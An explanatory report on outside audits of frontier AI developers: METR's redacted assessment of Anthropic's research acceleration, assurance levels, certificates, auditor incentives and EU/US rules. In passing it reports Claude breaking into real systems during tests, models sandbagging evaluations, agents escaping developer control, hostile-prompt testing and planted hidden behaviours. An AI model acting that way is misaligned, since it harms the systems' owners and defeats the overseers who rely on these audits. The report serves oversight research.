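The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

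Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would still allow another reading, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so its timeline could include models that were never publicly released.

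Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff had said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up model improvement by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result.

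METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed that threshold.

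### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down.

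The published benchmark analysis is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration (1.1 times) to nearly a tripling (2.9 times). To accept "about twice", readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. They also have to trust METR that AI was the cause, because Anthropic redacted its reasons for thinking so as well. Cotra works at METR, but she couldn't check those reasons either, because she was not on the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

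The threshold depends on what caused the acceleration. Suppose progress has doubled. Without AI, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, but 1.7 times if AI accounts for only 30%. In the second case, most of the acceleration would come from something else, such as hiring, which one researcher told METR was probably the biggest factor. The benchmark scores would look the same in both cases. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

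Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that competitors could use to speed up their own work. That reason is respectable, since a guide to faster AI research could speed up everyone, but it is also commercially convenient. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it.

Still, Anthropic couldn't change METR's conclusions, and METR had the right to tell readers that evidence was missing and whether its findings depended on it. By contrast, an employer in New York can withhold an unwelcome audit entirely. The redactions also don't seem to have hidden evidence that would support critics of METR's estimate. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the one it could publish.

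Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means and tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. The November assessment falls well short of this standard, more because of Anthropic's choice than METR's.

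### The review from May

METR had reviewed Anthropic on the same subject six months earlier, with less access. In February 2026 Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model.

METR (2026) criticized the survey in its May review for its small sample, overly coarse questions, and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

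In May, evidence from outside Anthropic supported a claim that the company's own evidence didn't. Readers could follow most of METR's objections, such as that a missing survey answer isn't a "no". By November, METR could build its own estimate from internal data, which is a far better way to answer the question than criticising a survey. But readers could check less of that estimate, so better access improved METR's knowledge more than the public's.

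### Reasons to trust METR

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, so it didn't have the usual reason to please a client. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work.

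METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and argues that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw if they were held to the standards for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Readers who know about these ties can discount METR's conclusions, but they can't work out from the disclosure how large the discount should be.

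METR's record of public disagreement is better evidence. An evaluator that only wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic would probably not have called the company's risk report "far from adequate" or pointed out a counting error. Yet METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and again in May 2026, October and November. METR may have been right. But a group that needs Anthropic's goodwill might produce the same pattern, because it might find it easier to criticize the company's reasoning than to call its models dangerous.

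METR does need that goodwill, because Anthropic invited it and could decline individual requests for data. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. The cancellation prevented METR from reaching a conclusion on this but did not suppress an existing one. METR notes that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

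METR has gained some control over what it publishes about Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR changed only minor wording and some details of its method after the company commented. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's, and METR publishes its own results. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing in Japanese for the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its risk analysis. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, so Gyges thinks METR has no real authority under it. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, so it could replace METR without giving up outside review.

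METR acknowledged early on that its review methods wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game them. A reviewer who reads what a company chooses to supply can find flaws in an honest argument, but is much less likely to discover that the company left something out.

A second group with the same access could test METR's judgment without making the evidence public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. It also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body inside Anthropic meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

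### Staff, weeks and what a model could do

The November assessment took about two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks, or some 28 person-weeks. At $10,000 per person per month, the rate assumed earlier for AISI's team, that labor would cost about $65,000. Even at three times that rate, it would cost less than $200,000, which a foundation or a government could easily pay. These estimates exclude the time Anthropic's staff had to spend collecting data and sitting for interviews.

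Models could do some of the work, such as checking a survey table for miscounted answers or reading records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. A person spending one minute on each of those would have needed about 85 working years.

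But the reason for that search shows the limits of automation. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and reported three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the July search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. A model can only find incidents in the transcripts it is given. In this case, preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to check again before METR had found anything.

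An auditor who uses a model to read Anthropic's confidential records also has to choose which model to use. Anthropic's risk report includes a review of the misalignment argument by Claude, which is cheap but hardly independent, since Anthropic makes Claude. An auditor might prefer a competitor's model, but Anthropic would be unlikely to send its confidential records to OpenAI. An open model could run on Anthropic's own computers, so the records wouldn't have to leave the company. People would still have to interview staff, negotiate over redactions and decide what ambiguous evidence means.

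METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If it examined three kinds of risk at each of these five companies twice a year, and each assessment took 28 person-weeks, the 30 assessments would take 840 person-weeks, or about 18 people working full time. Placing a team of six inside each company would take 30 people. Either is affordable, but it would be harder to find that many experts without close ties to the companies.

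METR can cover more companies if it asks a narrower question. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control, and it covered a single month. Except where METR noted otherwise, none of the report's conclusions depended on redacted information. But an assessment of such a short period goes out of date quickly. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, they improved as much during the eleven weeks of the November assessment as they once did in five months.

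## AI Assurance Levels and other proposals for showing how good an audit is

METR can ask readers to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see, partly because it has a public record of disagreeing with AI companies. A new auditor has no such record, and a hospital or insurer that reads her report can't easily tell how much she checked herself and how much she accepted from the company. Several organisations now offer grades, conditions or certificates meant to help.

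### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed scheme comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank co-founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. AVERI is trying to work out how to make outside audits of leading AI companies "effective and universal", as Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI*. In the paper that accompanied the launch in January 2026, he and his colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels.

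A level describes how confident an auditor can be in her conclusion. It is not a safety rating, since an auditor doing a level 3 audit could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor can conclude | Deception she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | She found no glaring problems in this system | Any deliberate concealment |
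| 2 (moderate) | A partial view inside the main models; samples of logs and computing records; staff interviews | Months | The company did what it said in the areas she examined | Long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| 3 (high) | Full access to all models; the right to examine anything and interview anyone relevant | Several years | The claim is very likely true of the whole company | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties |
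| 4 (very high) | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Continuous | The claim holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a company says that no model it runs will help a user break into a computer network, because a filter blocks such requests. At level 1, an auditor spends three weeks sending hacking requests to the company's main model. The model writes working attacks when the filter is off, but the filter blocks nearly all the requests when it is on. She can report that the filter works on this model, but she has only the company's word that customers get the same filter and that it runs no other models.

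At level 2 she has several months. She confirms that customers get the version she tested, reruns some of the company's own tests and asks engineers how they decide when to switch the filter off. She might learn that the company relaxed the filter for a large customer. She would still miss an unfiltered model in a department whose records weren't in her sample.

At level 3 she can see every model and follow every large training run as it happens, so the company could hide the unfiltered model only by falsifying the monitoring. Level 4 is meant to catch even that by adding hardware that proves which software ran on it, rewards for whistleblowers, and a second team that shares no tools or data with the first. Brundage and colleagues think this level may be needed to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

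The unfiltered model is an example of what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the thing she examined but wrong about the company. Another example is a company that guards its public product well but stores its model weights carelessly, so a thief could steal them and run the model without the filter. To avoid such errors, they want auditors to assess the company as a whole.

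By contrast, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply to one version of one service in one use, never to a developer or a brand. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the second use needs an outside audit. The two proposals suit different readers. A government worried about theft of model weights needs to know about the company, while a hospital needs to know how a chatbot behaves with its own patients, which even a level 4 audit of the developer might not cover.

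### What is feasible so far

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

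In January they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. With heavy investment, level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. The main difficulty is showing that the company has left nothing out. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick, and an auditor has no reliable way to rule out either.

Audits don't always fit the levels. METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on interviews and internal data, as a level 2 audit would, but METR had no direct access to the unreleased models, so in that respect the assessment fell short of level 1.

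AVERI has since tried one way of giving auditors safer access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished safety questions. The pilot put both the questions and the model's weights inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. This kept Google from seeing the questions and AVERI from seeing the weights.

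The encryption added less than 5% to the computing overhead. The main burden was the legal agreements and the review of each side's code. Nobody published a safety score from the test. The test still required some trust in Google, because AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's own services to verify the enclave.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, mainly to keep findings up to date. Software could watch a model's public interface for changes in behaviour, and the audit's level could drop automatically when something important changes. They also suggest that models could summarise documents too sensitive for auditors to read. This would give auditors access to more information, but they would have to trust that the summary included any damaging detail, even a single sentence in a long report. Brundage and colleagues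 still want people to probe systems freely, because standard procedures miss new kinds of failure. Auditors may spend what automation saves on more computation.

Auditors state the level in their own reports, which makes it a less reliable signal of an audit's quality. The level also depends mostly on access and time, so an auditor could spend six months inside a company, claim level 2 and still base her conclusion on a broken benchmark. Someone else would have to check both the level and the work.

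### Conditions and certificates

In December 2025 eight testing groups, including METR, AVERI and Meridian Labs, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators' pay must not depend on the result, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. They must be free to choose their methods and measures, instead of confirming tests the company picked. The standard also covers disclosure of who did the work, its scope, and any limits on access or publication.

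A reader can look for these disclosures in a report but can't tell whether they are complete. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to check which assessments meet AEF-1. An evaluator who meets every condition can still get the answer wrong, because she is free to choose a bad method. She may also go easy on a company she hopes will invite her back, even if her fee for this job is fixed.

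ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and reviews its own performance. Accreditation bodies in turn assess the certifiers. Schellman, a large compliance auditor, was the first certifier accredited for this work by ANAB, an American accreditation body.

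This arrangement gives some assurance that the certifier is competent, but the certificate covers the company's procedures rather than its products. A company could record every year that its chatbot sometimes encourages delusions, such as a user's belief that they can hear their pet's thoughts, then discuss the risk at the required meeting and decide to accept it. It could keep its certificate even if the chatbot's behavior never changed.

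SOC 2 reports are similar evidence and are familiar to buyers of business software. An accountant examines a company's controls for protecting data, under rules set by the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period of months. It can show that few employees could read customers' files, but not whether an AI agent would email those files to a stranger who asked for them.

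AIUC-1, a standard owned by the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), is meant to fill that gap for agents. Sensiba, a firm that audits against it, says that auditors review the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it is certified. AIUC and the AICPA have an offering that combines SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 and includes quarterly retesting. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accountants, holds AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

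Of these certificates, AIUC-1 comes closest to answering a customer's question, because it involves attacking the product. Cheap automated testing presumably makes it affordable to repeat the attacks every three months. But a developer that updates its agent weekly will release about a dozen untested versions between tests. And an agent that withstands 3,000 hostile prompts could still fail on one in a thousand, which is too many if it receives a million such prompts a day.

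The certificate also leaves important choices to the vendor seeking it. Zeltser, in a critique of AIUC-1, notes that it doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to certify and which tools and data to include. A bank buying an agent should therefore ask whether the certificate covers that agent. The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC runs the technical tests and accredits the auditors itself, whereas an outside body, ANAB, accredits Schellman for its ISO work. When the accounting firm KPMG had an agent certified, it announced that it would also join the consortium that helps shape the standard. Users of a standard often know best how to improve it, but they also benefit if it stays easy to pass.

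### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The audited company usually picks and pays the auditor, and apart from AEF-1's ban on pay that depends on results, these signals do little about that. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that this arrangement can matter a lot.

Many factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but when the researchers had the emissions measured independently, the figure was 59%.

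They then worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit.
- A separate team repeated a random 20% of the readings, which are known as back-checks.
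- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how well the readings matched the back-checks.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more accurate under the new one, so a switch to better auditors can't explain the improvement. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters cut the most. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, nobody knows how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund or the back-checks.

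The result is strong evidence that an auditor who depends on the audited company for work will distort the findings, and that this problem can be fixed. It applies best to audits that resemble a pollution reading, such as New York's bias audits, because hundreds of employers need the same calculation from the same kind of data. The city could draw an auditor from a list for each employer, pay the auditor from a common fund and have someone recalculate a fifth of the ratios from the raw records.

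Audits of the leading AI companies are harder to organise this way because there are only a handful of such companies and few auditors with the right skills. Random assignment could send a group that specialises in bioweapons to judge a company's defences against hackers. Auditors also have to weigh mixed evidence, so two honest auditors may disagree, and a bonus for matching the back-check might teach them to guess what the other will say. The auditors in Gujarat mostly seem to have known the truth and left it out, whereas someone auditing an AI company may fail to find the problem. Better incentives help with that only to the extent that they make the auditor search more thoroughly.

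The plants also had a reason to respond, because Gujarat's regulator could punish them and even close them. An AI company that gets a bad report from a truthful auditor may face no penalty.

### Who else could pay

Donations and payments from AI companies now fund AI evaluators. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but according to MINT Research, it accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, whose model it tested in the pilot. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on who controls computing power and access to models, as well as money. By that standard, AVERI is more independent than an auditor on a company's payroll, but any of the six companies could make its work more expensive by ending that free use.

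Insurers are an attractive alternative because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. Brundage and colleagues call them natural employers of auditors. But this incentive applies only to losses the insurer has agreed to cover. Some insurers are already moving to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and no policy could pay for the worst catastrophes. An insurer would also have little reason to publish what its auditor found.

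Customers could also pay for audits. If 200 hospitals split the cost of a $500,000 audit equally, each would pay $2,500. But hospitals could read the published summary without contributing, so many would probably refuse to pay.

A levy on AI companies avoids this problem, and it could be small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, 0.2% would pay for a $1 million audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the companies would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, collecting the first contributions. An auditor would then not depend on any single company, but she could still depend on all of them together if the forum also decided who got the money.

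A government could run the fund instead, which would suit a regulator that wants honest audits but would be less suitable for one that wants its national companies to win. On the social network X, Brundage raised a simpler rule, that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. This would remove the most harmful part of the old Gujarat system while companies still paid for the audits, but someone else would have to choose the auditors.

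Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these models, because there is little evidence about how they work in practice. They call for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry gets used to paying auditors directly.

### Cheap tests as back-checks

Automation helps back-checks more than any other part of the Gujarat system. In Gujarat, someone had to drive to each plant and measure its chimney emissions again, whereas an oversight body with the right access could rerun an auditor's conversations with a chatbot remotely.

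Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot reinforced delusions in 10 of 1,000 conversations, or 1%. The oversight body reruns 300 of her scenarios and finds 15 cases, though a 1% rate would give about three. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The company may have changed the chatbot's model since the audit, the auditor's and oversight body's judge models may score conversations differently, or the auditor may have made up her results. People would have to read the transcripts and check the chatbot's model version before accusing her of misconduct.

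To find out whether the auditor chose easy scenarios, the body would need a second set that she hasn't seen, written and graded by different models. It should expect scores on the two sets to differ somewhat even if she is honest, because they depend so much on the set-up. A large gap would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that she was careless.

In the cost example from the start, running and grading a test costs $500 and the whole audit costs $5,300. If the body repeats the test for one audit in five, back-checks add an average of $100 per audit, or about 2%. They would expose an auditor who invented her scores, but not one who ran the test properly and skipped the $4,000 of validation. To catch the second auditor, people would have to grade a sample of transcripts by hand. If they did this for one audit in five and noticed the problem half the time, she would have a 10% chance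 of getting caught. Skipping validation would then lose her money on average if the penalty exceeded $40,000, and losing the right to audit would cost most firms more than that.

An oversight body could also test auditors before they start work. AuditBench's models with hidden behaviours would make a good test. If an auditor missed a planted loyalty to a foreign government, that would be a reason to doubt their ability. Passing would be weaker evidence that an auditor is competent, because natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

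None of this works for evidence that a machine can't reproduce, such as an interview with an engineer who has since left. A second auditor with the same access would have to repeat that part of the audit to check it. Doing this for one in five level 1 audits, at around $450,000 each, would add about $90,000, or 20%, to the average cost.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a permanent body to do this checking. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An equivalent for AI would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and take away their accreditation. A private nonprofit could run it and pay enough to attract experts, with governments approving its standards. They want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing, to keep the industry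 from controlling it.

They also propose accreditation in tiers, with separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity. The United States is still some way from such a system. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord, but the accord sets no qualifications for them. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. As Kalkar and colleagues point out, the law doesn't require any AI company to use the designated organisations.

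Some of the usual safeguards would be hard for small auditors to meet. In accounting, a firm's independence typically comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its fees. A specialist with five equal clients gets 20% of her fees from each. She would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven leading AI companies willing to hire her. A big consultancy meets the limit easily because most of its income comes from elsewhere, though it may be selling other services to the same AI company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

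Security rules have a similar effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that vetting staff and escorting them around a company can make a review slower and more expensive. If accreditation and vetting cost $50,000 a year, a group that does two audits a year has to add $25,000 to the price of each, while a firm that does fifty adds $1,000. Lawsuits are also a bigger threat to a small group, so it might sensibly decline to audit the most dangerous systems.

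Brundage and colleagues propose letting small specialists work as subcontractors under a lead auditor, and letting people without accreditation do limited technical work. Audits would still use both groups' skills, but the lead auditor, probably a large firm, would decide whom to hire and what the report says.

Established groups may also write rules that suit themselves. Some members of the AI Evaluator Forum carry out evaluations under the conditions they wrote. AVERI proposes assurance levels, performs audits and endorsed an Illinois law that requires audits, and AIUC's co-founder co-wrote AVERI's paper. This overlap is hard to avoid because the field has so few experts, and it doesn't mean the rules are bad. But it is a good reason to judge newcomers by back-checks and planted faults rather than by the length of their manuals, since a three-person group can pass those tests as well as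 KPMG can.

Paperwork is the easiest thing for a standard to require and now also the easiest for an auditor to produce, so an accreditor who mainly reads documents will learn less and less about the auditor. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and that standards revised every few years will fall behind systems that change within months. AIUC updates AIUC-1 quarterly, which helps the standard keep up but doesn't stop audits from becoming a checkbox exercise, since an up-to-date checklist can still be easy to fill in.

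## The European and American rules on outside assessment

Checking the auditors only matters if AI companies have to hire them. Four sets of rules for the most advanced models now address whether they must. The European Union has a code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the AI Act, its main law on AI. In the United States, six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Illinois has passed a law that requires audits, and members of Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act.

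| | EU code of practice | White House accord | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Voluntary | Binding, with audits from 2028 | A bill, not yet law |
| Who needs an assessment | Signatories whose models pose a "systemic risk" | The six signatories | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI in three years, with extra duties from $10 billion |
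| Who does it | An outside evaluator who is an expert on the risk | An independent auditor or evaluator | An independent third party with relevant experience | An auditor with no financial stake in the company, plus a licensed verifier for the largest |
| Access | Whatever the tests need | Not specified | All materials reasonably necessary | Records, staff and systems |
| Standard | How much risk the model poses | Whether the company's controls work | The company's own safety framework | The company's own framework and, for the largest, whether it is good enough |
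| Who sees the result | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | A committee of the company's board | No state body has an explicit right to the full report | The public sees a redacted report, and the Commerce Department can see the full one |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million a day |
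| Is one cheap benchmark run enough? | No, but it can help a company avoid outside evaluation | Nothing rules it out | Only if the company promised no more than that | No for the verifier, possibly for the auditor |

### High-risk systems in Europe

Most systems that the AI Act classes as "high-risk" don't need an outside assessor. The Act's main list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including hiring, education and policing. In seven of them, the company that makes the system checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

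In the eighth area, biometrics such as face recognition, a company can still assess itself if it fully applies official European standards. Otherwise it must be assessed by a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has approved. Outside bodies also check AI in products that already needed an outside check, such as many medical devices.

A program that screens résumés therefore needs an outside audit in New York City but not in Paris. The European rules require more in other ways, covering data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, while New York mainly requires impact ratios. A vendor in Paris could have a model write 10,000 test résumés and include the results in its documentation. A regulator might examine them later, but no outsider has to check whether the test was valid before the product goes on sale.

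The duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them this year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code

Separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude have applied since August 2025. The strictest are for models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Developers must test these models and reduce the risks, but they may do the testing themselves.

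The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds rules on outside evaluation in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a company must have independent outside evaluators test its model in addition to its own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to keep the company's secrets. The code's list of qualifications includes nothing about who pays them.

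The company must give the evaluators enough access, information and time. It also may not store or analyse their test questions without permission, because it could use them to train its next model to pass.

The code also sets standards for the tests, which should be valid and repeatable, bring out everything the model can do, and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. An automated benchmark can help meet these standards, but a single run with default settings would not be enough, because a small token budget can hide much of what a model can do, as AISI's hacking tests showed.

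### How to avoid an outside evaluation

The code excuses a company from outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. To qualify, the company has to show that the new model does no better than the earlier one on "light-weight benchmarks" relevant to the risk. It must also know of no other difference that would make the new model more dangerous. Quick automated tests can therefore help a company avoid the need for an outside evaluation, though they can't replace one.

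Chance can make a more capable model look similar to an earlier one. Suppose the earlier model solves 50% of hacking tasks and the new one would solve 55% in the long run. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the new model will score no higher than the earlier one about a quarter of the time. The code reduces this problem by requiring that result on every relevant benchmark. With four such independent benchmarks, the chance that the new model scores no higher on all four falls below 1%.

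Benchmarks that have become too easy are a bigger problem, because adding more of them doesn't help. If both models score 97%, they look equally safe no matter how much they differ on harder tasks. Easy public benchmarks may also have made DeepSeek V4's lag look smaller than it was. The code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude the easiest ones, but the company makes the comparison itself.

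The code also excuses a company that has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. It suggests a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the company may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Without this exception, a shortage of bioweapons experts could delay every release. But it gives companies a reason not to search hard for an evaluator. A company that offers $5,000 for a month of specialist work will probably get no applicants. It then has to explain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, why it used no outside evaluator, and the AI Office could ask what fee it offered.

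### Free access for researchers

Signatories also promise that, after releasing a model, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to any written reasoning it produces. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards; AISI needed such a version from OpenAI for its hacking test. The duty doesn't apply to a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

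Companies may not sue these evaluators or close their accounts because of their tests or what they publish. In return, the evaluators must follow certain rules, such as protecting users' data. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues asked for.

This rule helps small groups with cheap tools more than any other rule here. A university team could run Petri or Bloom on a model without its safeguards and pay nothing for access. But the company would first have to choose the team from among the applicants, using criteria that the company writes and publishes. The promise also covers only testing, not the collection of public posts, so it wouldn't have helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

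### The Commission's own powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from a company, and if the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The company has to provide access, which can include source code. (Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

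AISI and CAISI have to negotiate with companies for early access to closed models, whereas the Commission can fine a company that refuses it access. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

Cheap tests could help the AI Office decide when to use these powers. It can run Petri on a public chatbot without anyone's permission, and a few hundred transcripts of bad behavior would be a good reason to demand internal records. It would still need skilled staff to read those records.

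### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed the accord on 29 September 2026. (OpenAI sent its president.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use.
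- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees them.

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. Each company "will aim" to convene it by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

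On this timetable, an auditor may start work a month before the company has the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to check. The companies also have only four weeks to find one. If a company had opened a public call on 4 December and kept it open for the 20 business days that the EU code suggests, it would still be taking applications on 31 December. Most companies will probably hire an auditor they already know. That could turn out well for Anthropic, which already works with METR.

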